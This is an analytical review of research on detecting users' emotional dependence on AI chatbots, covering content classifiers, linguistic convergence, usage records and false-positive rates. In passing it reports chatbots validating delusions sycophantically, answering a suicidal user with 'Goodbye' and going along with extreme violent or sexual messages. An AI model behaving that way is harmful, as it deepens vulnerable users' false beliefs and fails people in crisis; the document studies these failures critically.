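On companion apps, much of the emotional mirroring seems to come from the chatbot. *Illusions of Intimacy* covers over 30,000 conversations from screenshots that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A classifier scored each message for eight emotions. Users' and chatbots' emotions followed each other more closely within a conversation than in random pairings. The chatbots' replies tracked the user's previous message most strongly for joy and love, and users were the first to express seven of the eight emotions strongly.

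The order is uncertain because the excerpts averaged only five or six turns and could begin in the middle of a conversation. Users also chose which excerpts to post, often because they were funny or shocking. The researchers report an average emotional similarity of .46 between a message and its reply and test whether this is above zero. Their emotion scores cannot be negative, so the similarity cannot be either, and comparing it with the similarity of random pairs is much more informative than testing it against zero.

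The researchers argue that mirroring makes users feel attached, but they did not measure attachment or follow what happened to the people who posted. They found that forums about AI companions shared many members with forums about mental health. This fits the idea that people in distress seek out AI companions, but it is not evidence of how the companions affect them.

Mirroring can be harmful even if it has no effect on attachment. In one exchange, a user wrote that they planned to end their life that night, and the chatbot answered "Goodbye". The chatbots went along with roughly 60–70% of messages that contained extreme sexual or violent language, and rarely refused. Those percentages are rough because GPT-4.1 categorized the replies, and its labels matched those of human raters only about 61% of the time.

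A more specific theory of harm concerns AI-associated delusions, persistent false beliefs that a person develops through long conversations with a chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) proposes that three behaviors of AI systems may combine in an "amplification spiral". The assistant copies the user's words and sentence structures (linguistic alignment), builds on the user's personal history and ideas, and validates beliefs instead of questioning them (sycophancy).

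Suppose a man tells an assistant that his neighbour's porch light is sending him signals. The assistant also calls them "signals", suggests what they could mean given his old job in the army, and praises him for noticing. The reply sounds familiar to him and gives him no reason to doubt his belief. He returns the next night with a more elaborate version, and the assistant responds the same way.

Researchers have documented each habit separately, but nobody has shown that they combine in this way. Augustin and colleagues write that whether more linguistic alignment makes delusions more likely "remains to be studied", and they stress that nobody has established that an AI caused a delusion in any reported case. They consider sycophancy potentially the most important of the three habits. They cite an analysis of 391,562 messages from 19 people's chat logs, in which over 70% of the chatbot's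 messages were sycophantic and conversations tended to continue after the chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest.

The case for linguistic alignment is weaker. Augustin and colleagues give the example of a man who panicked because he thought his AI partner had disappeared. The chatbot, which usually wrote at length, replied in short sentences like his. But a sensible person might also speak briefly to someone in a panic. Alignment is also hard to separate from sycophancy in ordinary chat logs, because an assistant that agrees with a user will repeat some of the user's words. To separate the two, an experiment would have to vary how much the assistant copied the user's wording while keeping its agreement constant.

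Even if the hypothesis is right, it would do little to justify monitoring users' convergence as a sign of emotional dependence. All three habits are the assistant's, and someone can be delusional without being emotionally dependent. Strong alignment in a log would be a reason to examine the assistant's behavior.

### The missing study of later dependence

No published study appears to have tested whether users who converge on an assistant are more likely to become dependent on it later. Some studies have tracked dependence over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) did so in a four-week trial of ChatGPT use. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 22 participants (14.8%) reported at least one of five symptoms of dependence at the end. People who came to see the AI as more humanlike also tended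 to become more attached to it (a correlation of .43). If seeing the AI as humanlike increases attachment, a clumsy imitation of the user's style could weaken attachment, since Brandt and Wang's imitator seemed less humanlike.

The existing experiments can provide part of the evidence that the missing study would. Experiments by Castiello and colleagues and by Kleinert and colleagues show that people can adjust their tone and self-disclosure to a partner within minutes. But in these experiments, as in the Afghan trial and the one by Brandt and Wang, the researchers limited how long people talked and paid them to take part, so the results can't show whether anyone would have been unable to stop. The people in the companion chats talked by choice, but there is no record of how they fared.

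A direct test would need both chat logs and repeated questionnaires. Researchers could measure how far each person's writing moved toward a fixed sample of the assistant's prose during the first month, then test whether that movement predicted dependence several months later. They would have to account for each person's exposure to the assistant's text and how dependent they were at the start. Otherwise, people who were already dependent could appear to confirm the theory only because they used the assistant more.

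Such a study would also have to be large. If convergence and dependence correlated at .09, the figure used earlier to illustrate a weak link, researchers would need about 970 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The longitudinal study with 22 affected participants had about 150 people in total.

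## Can dependence be detected from what users say?

Language models can recognise much of what emotionally dependent users say, such as "you're the only one I can talk to". Researchers have used them to classify millions of conversations. These classifiers flag more conversations from heavy users and from people who call ChatGPT a friend, but none of these studies has shown that they identify which users are dependent. They are still the benchmark for any style measure, because they are designed to detect dependence directly, while inferring it from convergence takes several uncertain steps.

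### How the classifiers work

The best-known set of classifiers comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes EmoClassifiers, 25 prompts that each put one question to a language model. Five broad questions cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence in the conversation as a whole. The other 20 are narrower: twelve cover signs in the user's messages, such as affection towards the chatbot, a preference for it over people, or a fear of addiction; six cover cues in the assistant's messages, such as pet names and mirroring; and two cover an exchange between user and assistant. The model gets a narrower question only if it has answered yes to a related broad one, which saves a lot of computing because most conversations have little emotional content.

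One question asks about distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and its examples include frustration when the chatbot is down, slow "or otherwise failing to serve the user's purpose". Someone who swears at the assistant because it keeps producing broken spreadsheet formulas could fit that description. The broad questions should screen out most such conversations, but perhaps not one in which the user also mentions having a terrible week.

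Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. In the trial described below, one positive message was enough to flag a whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues tested a correction:

score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

N is the number of messages in the conversation, m is the number flagged, K is the length of a standard conversation, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is the chance that K messages drawn at random would include at least one flagged message. With K set to 10, a hundred-message conversation with one flagged message scores .10 instead of 1, and one with ten flagged messages scores .67. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to everyone else's, but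 more use was still associated with more flags.

### Do the flags match what users report?

In late 2024, Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. They focused on "power users", who had been among the 1,000 most active users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. In a group of about 6,000 users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the rates stayed level or fell for most users and rose for a few. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in the users' lives caused the increases.

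About 400 of these users had also answered a survey. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations flagged by the broad classifiers, and more in which they expressed affection, attributed human qualities to ChatGPT or sought support. Flags also correlated with survey answers about being upset if the model changed. The classifiers therefore detect something that users also report about themselves, but users can consider ChatGPT a friend without depending on it, and the survey had no full scale of dependence. The survey also appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so many keen voice users may never have seen the survey.

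The four-week trial did measure dependence, with a questionnaire that covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. The 981 people who finished exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

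People who spent more time with ChatGPT triggered the classifiers more often, and the heaviest users also reported rising dependence. However, Phang and colleagues compared flags and dependence with time spent but not with each other, so heavy use may be the only link between them.

People who were lonelier at the start of the trial triggered the classifiers more, but the researchers saw no similar pattern when they made the more direct comparison with starting dependence scores. This may be because few participants were dependent at all, which would make a correlation hard to detect even with a good classifier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the first full account of the trial, reports an average dependence score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, when the researchers took their starting measurement.

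The random assignment provides another test of whether flags measure dependence. People assigned personal topics, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, triggered the classifiers more often, as expected. If flags were a good measure of dependence, these people should also have become more dependent. Fang and colleagues initially found them slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics. The later abstract, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of any experimental condition. A change of topic can therefore produce more flags without a detectable change in dependence, so a monitor may wrongly flag users as dependent because they are talking about a bereavement or divorce.

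The choice between voice and text can also mislead. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotional cues. They suggest that people who want emotional conversations choose voice. A company that set its threshold using text conversations would flag many people because they prefer voice.

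The trial also provides little evidence about the people it is most important for a monitor to detect. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited completed it, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed more than three daily surveys in a row. They could not observe whether someone tried to give up ChatGPT for a week and failed, because they would have excluded a participant who succeeded.

### Which statements count as signs of dependence?

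Nguyen and colleagues built a more detailed list of signs and checked it by hand. They narrowed about 600 candidate papers to 44, which yielded 14 behaviours visible in a transcript. The transcripts came from an earlier survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, 167 of whom agreed to donate their conversations. After excluding people who had sent only screenshots, the team had 155 transcripts. They removed 41 that were entirely role-play, which left 114 from 110 people.

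Three to five of the researchers read each transcript and coded every user message. The table shows how often they found each behaviour. The last column gives the best score from the automatic detectors, where 1 is perfect.

| Behaviour | Times coded | Transcripts | Best detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 | .848 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | .700 |
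| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | .912 |
| Emotional dependence on the AI | 178 | 16 | .784 |
| Deferring to it on emotional judgments | 87 | 13 | .931 |
| Distress when it breaks its role | 42 | 8 | .773 |
| Picking up emotions from it | 32 | 9 | .909 |
| Distress about the bond | 27 | 2 | .955 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 | .909 |
| Distress after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | .778 |
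| Claims of exclusivity | 16 | 5 | .957 |
| Feeling less alone | 7 | 4 | 1.000 |
| No need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | .000 |
| Compulsive return | 1 | 1 | .000 |

At least one coded behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts but in only 9.8% of the 12,726 user messages. Five transcripts contained 60.7% of the coded messages, and two of those five contained 43%. Among transcripts with any coded messages, the median number was four. A monitor that reacted to any single sign would flag most of these users, while one that counted signs would get most of its count from a handful of people.

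The most common behaviours are the weakest evidence of dependence. Sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a companion make up 62% of everything Nguyen and colleagues coded. Claiming exclusivity, having no need to talk to others and returning compulsively are much closer to the definition of dependence, but together make up 1.3%. Even the "emotional dependence" code means looking to the AI for comfort or support, which is closer to ordinary emotional reliance. The team acknowledges that no single behaviour establishes a problem and argues for looking at recurring combinations.

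By contrast, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, did not count personal disclosure alone as attachment. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. They mainly studied whether the assistant distorts people's beliefs, values or actions, but they also rated users' attachment as none, mild, moderate or severe. Under their instructions, sharing trauma, health fears or relationship problems, however personal the details, counts as attachment only if the user also depends emotionally on the AI's responses or talks about having a relationship with it.

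Under these rules, a user who describes her anxiety at length and thanks the assistant for helping her organise her thoughts is not attached. A user who wishes, while telling a friend about a problem, that she were telling the AI instead is moderately attached. A user is severely attached if her identity has become tied to the AI, for instance because she can no longer tell which thoughts are her own.

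The trial supports the stricter rule, since participants who discussed personal topics had more emotional conversations without becoming detectably more dependent. Nguyen and colleagues could reply that disclosure is still informative when combined with other signs, but a detector would need to give it much less weight than its frequency suggests.

The same instructions warn against treating writing style or heavy use as automatic signs of a problem, because these may only reflect how someone likes to communicate or how useful they find the AI. The warning also applies to the use of articles and pronouns, though Sharma and colleagues were probably thinking more of gushing or intense prose.

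The attachment rating does not measure dependence, because an openly romantic relationship with the AI can count as severe attachment even if the user is happy and has plenty of friends. A separate rating for reliance and dependency covers users who have trouble functioning without the assistant. Its severe cases include people who asked whether to shower or eat first, which could be a serious problem even without any affection. A detector for emotional dependence would have to combine the two ratings.

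Sharma and colleagues report 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment and 3,850 with moderate or severe reliance, each less than 0.3% of the sample. The 63.2% counts people with any of 14 signs, most of them mild, across whatever history they donated, while the 0.3% counts individual general-assistant conversations that met a much stricter threshold. The two figures therefore don't show that companion users are 200 times as likely to be dependent as Claude users.

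Some users state their dependence plainly. One group of moderately attached users described the AI as their only or main emotional outlet, and about half of them called this a problem but kept doing it. Users who say both are describing exclusivity and a loss of control, and a count of function words seems unlikely to provide better evidence of dependence.

### Why behaviour and harm are kept apart

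Nguyen and colleagues made a second list, of 35 kinds of harm, from 69 papers on relationships between people and between people and AI. A bad state of mind counts as harm only if it is linked to the AI. A user who is sad about a divorce and mentions it to Replika has not been harmed by Replika. But when one man told the chatbot that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, it responded by asking his name. He was distressed and angry, and his distress counts as harm because it was linked to the chatbot's reply.

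His case shows that harm can occur without much dependence, since he mostly seems to have wanted decent advice. Reliance without apparent harm is more common. The team found reliance behaviours in 72 transcripts and harm in 12, so at least five out of six people with the behaviours showed no harm in their transcripts, though some may have been harmed and never told the chatbot. Researchers who treated the behaviours as harmful by definition would have missed this, and would have counted people as harmed for enjoying a chatbot's company.

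The lists of behaviours and harms partly overlap. Emotional dependence is on the list of behaviours, and "dependency" and "attachment" are on the list of harms. Dependency accounts for 19 of the 117 harms the team coded, and for 11 of the 25 that occurred alongside emotional dependence. Part of the association between behaviour and harm therefore comes from having nearly the same item on both lists. A company that wanted to know which behaviours lead to harm would need to remove it from one of them.

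### How accurate are the detectors?

A detector can hardly be more reliable than the human judgments used to check it. Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The median was .73 for reliance behaviours and .78 for the harms they could assess, which is respectable for such subjective material. Agreement was lowest for compulsive return, at .531. All the coders were co-authors and had practised together on five transcripts, so outsiders using the same instructions would probably agree less.

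The team then gave each user message, with up to five messages on either side, to three open models: Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one version of the detector reached an F1 of .70 and also recognised messages without the behaviour well.

This result shows that language models can apply most of the definitions, but it probably overstates how well they would do on new users. The team tried many combinations of model and prompt, chose the best one for each behaviour, and reported its score on the same messages used to choose it. The rare behaviours also had very few test examples. The perfect score for "feeling less alone" is based on seven examples from four transcripts. The test sets contained one positive message for every four negatives,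 a much higher share of positives than in real logs, so a larger share of flagged messages would be false alarms in practice.

The two behaviours that every detector missed, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others, are among the closest to dependence. There were only six examples of the two combined, so the failure does not prove that models cannot recognise them. Compulsive return may also be hard to see in text. Only 63 of the original 130 donors had usable timestamps, and half of those histories covered about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show whether a person keeps coming back against their own wishes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that usage records and questionnaires may capture compulsive use better.

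Sharma and colleagues' classifier has a related limit, because it processes one conversation at a time and has to infer habits from remarks such as "I keep coming back". They checked it against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales, including attachment and reliance. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guesses on a four-level scale with ratings spread evenly would land within one level 62.5% of the time. It also counts confusion between "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, and a monitor would probably have to set its threshold between those two levels. Attachment was among the scales with the highest exact agreement, though with only 50 ratings per scale the differences between scales are uncertain.

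### What usage records can show

Time spent with a product is the simplest alternative to content and style as a signal of dependence, and at present it has the most direct evidence. A company can measure it without analysing what users write. Phang and colleagues found that total time predicted emotional engagement with ChatGPT better than any other factor they examined. In the trial, people who chose to use it more had consistently worse outcomes, including more dependence, whichever version they had been given.

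Time spent is still a poor guide to any one person. In the trial, its correlation with change in contact with friends and family was −.217, so it accounted for less than 5% of the variation. It is also unclear whether heavy use leads to dependence or the reverse, since people who feel dependent have a reason to use the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues point to research on video games in which heavily involved players did better than lonely people who played casually. Unsurprisingly, scores on the dependence questionnaire in the first week strongly predicted scores at the end, with a coefficient of .76. A company that wants to know who is dependent may well learn more by asking users than by counting hours, at least among those willing to answer honestly.

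Hours of use, a seemingly objective measure, also depend on assumptions. To compare text with voice, Phang and colleagues counted the time between two messages if it was under a minute, and otherwise assumed 15 seconds. If a user spends five minutes composing a message about her marriage, this method records 15 seconds of use. They found that it tended to underestimate time, presumably most for people who write slowly and at length.

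The timing of use might be a more specific sign of dependence than total time spent. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked about every symptom, often at unusual hours, and others who promised to stop asking and then sent "just one more question". Late-night use and quick returns look like signs of compulsion, but Sharma and colleagues did not test whether they predict dependence. People may also use an assistant late at night because they work night shifts or have a new baby.

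A return after a break is little evidence of dependence unless the user intended to stay away, which we can only learn from what she says. If she writes on Sunday that she is giving up the assistant for a month, and usage records show two hours of conversation on Monday night, she has tried to cut down and failed. Neither the message nor the usage records would show that alone. Combining content with usage seems more promising than improving either one separately, though it still wouldn't show why she came back, which might have been to meet a deadline.

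| | What users say | Convergence in function words | Usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a link to dependence | Flags go with calling ChatGPT a friend, but not clearly with starting dependence in the trial | No direct test | More voluntary use went with more dependence in the trial |
| Common causes of false alarms | Emotional topics, role-play | Exposure to the assistant's prose, topic, message length | Work, insomnia, spare time |
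| Can the user check the reason? | Yes, if the company shows her the messages | Hardly | Yes |
| Cost | Several questions to a language model per conversation | Simple counting, but months of text for each user | Almost nothing |

The difference in transparency matters to anyone who has to act on a flag. A reviewer can read the sentence that triggered a content classifier and see that the user was quoting a song, and the user can object that she was joking. Phang et al. and Sharma et al. have published their prompts, so outsiders can also argue about the definitions. If a company told a user that her pronoun use had moved half a percentage point towards the assistant's, neither she nor the reviewer would know how to respond.

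Measuring style is only slightly cheaper than classifying content. Phang and colleagues needed about 36 million classifications for their 3 million conversations, or 12 each. Sharma and colleagues cut their costs by first screening conversations with a small model, which left only 7% for the larger one. In a test on conversations that users had rated, the screening wrongly discarded about 9% of those with moderate or severe attachment, reliance, vulnerability or deference to the AI. A company could accept that loss or pay for better screening. Word counts are cheaper per message, but they need hundreds of messages from a user to be reliable, while one clear statement can be enough for a content classifier.

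### Could style add anything?

The strongest argument for measuring style is that some dependent users may never say they are dependent. Suppose a user asks the assistant quiz questions for three hours every night because she can't bear the silence in her flat. She never mentions loneliness or thanks the assistant, so a content classifier has nothing to flag. The students described earlier suggest that such users exist, because they often behaved as if they wanted company but rarely said they used AI for it. Usage records would already show the three hours, so a style measure would be useful only if it could distinguish her from someone who simply loves quizzes.

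People who spend more time with an assistant also read more of its prose, so convergence can correlate with dependence simply because both are related to hours of use. Suppose that hours correlate at .30 with dependence and at .50 with convergence, and that convergence has no other connection with dependence. Convergence will still correlate with dependence at .30 × .50 = .15. In a large sample, a company could easily mistake this correlation for a useful signal, even though it would add nothing to what the users' hours already show about dependence.

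Function words might also be harder to fake. If users learn that "I need you" brings up a list of helplines, some will stop typing it, but few people can control how often they write "the". This argument is reasonable but assumes that convergence is related to dependence. A person who hides her feelings from the monitor may also write more guardedly, which would change her style in ways nobody has studied.

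When wording does reveal something about a relationship, a language model can often interpret it better than a word-counting tool such as LIWC. The model can usually identify whom "we" refers to and whether an "I" comes from a pasted cover letter, which LIWC cannot do. Content classifiers can therefore capture much of the useful information in pronouns without the ambiguity of pronoun counts.

Role-play would remain difficult for both content classifiers and measures of linguistic convergence. A character who swears she cannot live without the hero would trigger most content classifiers, and two writers working on the same story have good reason to match each other's style. More than a quarter of the donated transcripts with usable text were pure role-play, and Nguyen and colleagues removed them by hand.

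The four-week trial may already have enough data for a short version of the missing study, which would test whether convergence predicts later dependence. Its researchers have the messages, hours of use, classifier results, and dependence scores from the first and last weeks, so they could check whether adding convergence to the other measures better predicts last-week dependence. However, only about 330 participants were assigned to text, and a sample of that size can reliably detect only correlations of about .15 or more.

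## How often would a monitor flag the wrong users?

Published estimates suggest that emotional dependence is rare among users of general assistants. If they are right, most of the people a monitor flags will not be dependent, even if the monitor is far more accurate than any style measure is likely to be. When only one user in several hundred is dependent, a small error rate among the others produces more false flags than correct ones.

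### How common is dependence?

The best-known base rate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer calculated that this came to 1.2 million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer figure.

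OpenAI's detector flags signs such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to emotional dependence, but the 0.15% figure is based on potential signs rather than assessments of individual users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the same figure as evidence of "pathological emotional dependence", which it describes in terms of craving, submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Many users with a heightened attachment presumably don't fit that description, so pathological dependence is probably rarer.

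The estimate also depends on the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector finds 80% of the attached users and OpenAI counted the flags without correcting for errors. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, the true share is about 0.125%. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, which is one more mistake for every 2,000 users, the true share is half that, about 0.06%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement matter a great deal for such rare events, and that its estimates may change materially.

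A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period, either. The yearly share would also be about 0.15% if the same users showed the signs every week, but it could in theory approach 8% if different users did each week.

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations rather than users. Anthropic's summary of their study puts severe attachment at about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance at 1 in 2,500. For both, moderate cases occurred in roughly 1 in 450 to 500 conversations and mild cases in about 1 in 150. Including mild and moderate attachment would therefore raise the base rate more than tenfold.

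Converting these rates into a share of users requires guessing how often attached users show their attachment. Assuming they have as many conversations as everyone else, about 1 user in 600 is severely attached if they show it in half of their conversations, which is close to OpenAI's figure. If they show it in 1 conversation out of 20, the share is about 1 in 60. Sharma and colleagues caution that their method does not give highly precise estimates.

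Dependence is probably more common on companion apps. Nguyen and colleagues found claims that the AI was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable in 5 (4.4%) of the 114 transcripts they coded. People who donate their chats are not a random sample, but 5% is a reasonable figure for testing how much a higher base rate would help.

### A million users

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of dependent users it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users it does not flag. Suppose a company monitors a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are dependent. With a sensitivity of 80%, the monitor flags 1,200 of them. With a specificity of 90%, it also flags 10% of the other 998,500 users, or 99,850 people. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged users who are dependent, is 1,200 out of 101,050, or 1.2%.

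In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Sensitivity is fixed at 80% throughout the table. This is generous, because a company that raises the threshold to avoid wrong flags will normally miss more dependent users.

| Base rate | Specificity | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
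| 0.15% | 90% | 1,200 | 99,850 | 1.2% |
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,200 | 9,985 | 10.7% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,200 | 999 | 54.6% |
| 5% | 90% | 40,000 | 95,000 | 29.6% |
| 5% | 99% | 40,000 | 9,500 | 80.8% |

The same monitor could therefore be fairly useful on a companion app but nearly useless on a general assistant. If a company tested it on companion users and then applied it to everyone, a much larger share of its flags would be wrong than the test suggested.

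Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of such a monitor. The one in the first row classifies 90% of users correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anybody would classify 99.85% correctly.

In the first row, a flagged user is eight times as likely to be dependent as the average user, but there are still 83 wrong flags for every correct one. Responding to flags is therefore justified only if it helps one dependent user more than it harms 83 others. That might be true of a gentle reminder to take a break. Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should require stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, and should not take high-stakes steps based on automated detection alone. They point out that acting on a wrong flag can do harm by interrupting a relationship that the user finds supportive.

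Repeated monitoring increases the number of users wrongly flagged. If a monitor with 99% specificity checked every user once a week, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 41% of non-dependent users at least once in a year. In practice, its mistakes would not be independent, because whatever caused a wrong flag one week would often still be present the next. Fewer users would therefore be wrongly flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

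A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a company gave everyone flagged in the first row another test with the same accuracy, and the two tests' errors were unrelated. That would leave 960 correct flags and 9,985 wrong ones, a positive predictive value of 8.8%. A second classifier run on the same conversations would probably repeat many of the first one's errors, so asking the users would be a more independent check.

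### What a small difference in style can do

The monitor in these examples is far better than the research on style suggests a real one would be. Researchers often measure the difference between two groups with d, the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. Nobody has measured d for dependent and other users on a convergence score, but given the weak links found so far, a value of 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, would not be surprising.

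With d = 0.2, a randomly chosen dependent user would outscore a randomly chosen one who is not dependent only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread.

If the company set the threshold for 90% specificity, the monitor would flag 14% of dependent users instead of 80%. In a million users, it would flag 210 correctly and 99,850 wrongly, for a positive predictive value of 0.21%. Picking users at random would do almost as well, at 0.15%. Raising the specificity to 99% would increase the positive predictive value only to 0.25%, and the monitor would find just 25 of the 1,500 dependent users.

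To reach a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% with a single score, d would have to be about 2.1, roughly the size of the height difference between men and women. Using style as a quick first filter before a more careful content check would not help either. At d = 0.2, a filter that passed on the top tenth of users would discard 86% of the dependent ones before the content check.

### Content detectors outside the test

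Content detectors do much better than this, but their published scores also look worse at a realistic base rate. The best detector that Nguyen and colleagues built for emotional dependence had a precision of .793, so about 79% of the messages it flagged were real cases. Its recall, or sensitivity, was .775. However, real cases made up one in five of the test messages, compared with 178 out of 12,726, or 1.4%, in the full set of transcripts.

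The scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the negative test messages. If it made mistakes at the same rate throughout the transcripts, its precision would fall from 79% to about 18%. For a detector with precision and recall both at 78%, which has nearly the same F1 score, precision would fall to 17%.

The real figure could be higher, because the test was deliberately hard. Half of the negative messages contained some other sign of reliance, compared with fewer than a tenth of the messages in the transcripts. If all the detector's mistakes came from the hard messages, its precision in the transcripts would be about 56%. The true figure is probably between 18% and 56%, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating their scores as estimates of precision in ordinary use. These figures are for companion apps. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of messages on a general assistant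 where only 0.03% were real cases, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

A perfect test score doesn't rule out many false alarms. One detector for claims of exclusivity made no wrong flags in testing, but its published scores imply that the test used about 12 real cases, and so about 240 negative messages over five rounds. A detector that wrongly flags 1.25% of negative messages would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 240 without a mistake. Only 16 of the 12,726 messages in the transcripts contained such a claim, so at that error rate about 8% of the detector's flags there would be correct.

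These figures are for single messages. A company could require several flags before acting on a user, which would remove many one-off mistakes but not those caused by how a particular person writes.

OpenAI's detector must be more specific than this. If 0.15% is the raw share of users it flags, it wrongly flags at most 0.15% of users, so its specificity is at least 99.85%. The company hasn't published the detector's sensitivity, but it acknowledges that finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives, as with a medical test for a rare disease.

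### Who gets flagged and who gets missed

Most wrong flags would probably fall on people who use an assistant for comfort or advice without depending on it, because there are many of them and they write the sort of thing that content detectors look for. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI, and almost half of those with severe psychological distress, had turned to it for help with their mental health. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites a lower figure, about 25% of users, from a nationally representative US survey. It also describes how people can receive emotional support without seeking it, when an assistant responds to a feeling they mentioned in passing.

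A quarter of one million users is 250,000 people, while OpenAI's rate implies that 1,500 of the million are dependent. If a detector wrongly flagged only 1% of the 250,000, that group alone would account for 2,500 wrong flags.

A monitor would be especially likely to wrongly flag people going through a bad time. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate one of their 14 reliance behaviours, sharing one's private life, with an invented user who says her parents have been fighting and it has been hard on her. Someone who has just lost a parent could send dozens of such messages in a week. A user may also need help for reasons other than dependence. After a chatbot encouraged one participant to see a therapist, she wrote about hating herself because she couldn't afford one. A message suggesting that she spend less time with the AI would not address that problem.

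A style measure might miss a bereaved user who is becoming dependent on the assistant, because if she writes "I" more often, her style could move away from the assistant's.

Fiction misleads human coders as well as detectors. Nguyen and colleagues removed the pure role-play by hand, but one of the 12 remaining transcripts with apparent harm still centred on an imagined breakup with a character who played the user's former partner. They also counted a user's question about the AI's "life as a spy" as a sign of treating the AI as a real companion. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifier for users who treat the AI as an authority also flagged people who did the reverse, by making the AI call them "Master". In one group of severely attached users, over half of the cases included an explicit statement that the relationship was real and not role-play, but in the rest an observer might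 have to guess which it was.

For several other groups, the likely errors follow from how the measures work, and a company would have to test whether they occur:

- **Second-language writers.** A Russian speaker may leave out English articles at first and start adding them after months of reading an assistant's replies. Her writing would move steadily towards the assistant's because her English was improving.
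- **People who paste text.** A user who pastes in a message from an ex that ends "I can't live without you", and asks how to reply, could trigger a content detector. One who keeps pasting back the assistant's drafts would appear to have adopted its style.
- **Autistic users.** OpenAI's example of a message that indicates emotional reliance comes from a user who likes talking to AIs "more than real people". An autistic person might write the same thing because typing is less tiring than conversation, as might someone with a stammer. Autistic people's writing varies too much to guess whether a style measure would flag them too often or too rarely.
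- **Terse users.** The median donor in the companion study had exchanged 47 messages with the AI. At about 20 words for each of the user's own messages, that is under 500 words, or a tenth of what it takes to estimate a pronoun rate to within one percentage point. A style monitor could not score this person at all.

A monitor can have high overall specificity and still wrongly flag many users in one group. Suppose second-language writers make up 5% of users, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of them but only about 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall specificity would still be about 99%, but about half of the wrong flags would be on second-language writers.

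### A study that could settle it

Nguyen and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time to see which signs come before harm. The study proposed earlier could show whether convergence predicts later dependence, but testing whether a monitor can flag the right individuals would take many more participants.

To estimate a sensitivity of around 80% to within eight percentage points, researchers need about 100 dependent users. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, they would have to recruit some 67,000 people at random to find that many. Recruiting heavy users and people with companion apps would be cheaper, but the researchers would then have to weight the results to match ordinary users, or the positive predictive value would look much too high. They would also need about 9,500 users who are not dependent to estimate a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 points. At the same base rate, that margin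 still allows predictive values from about 9% to 13%.

Participants would have to agree to share their logs, and many wouldn't. Only 43% of the companion users in the survey behind Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts donated usable text. At that rate, researchers would need to approach over 22,000 people to get 9,600 usable logs, and more if some participants dropped out. People who are most ashamed of their conversations might be the least willing to share them, and they could include many of the most dependent users.

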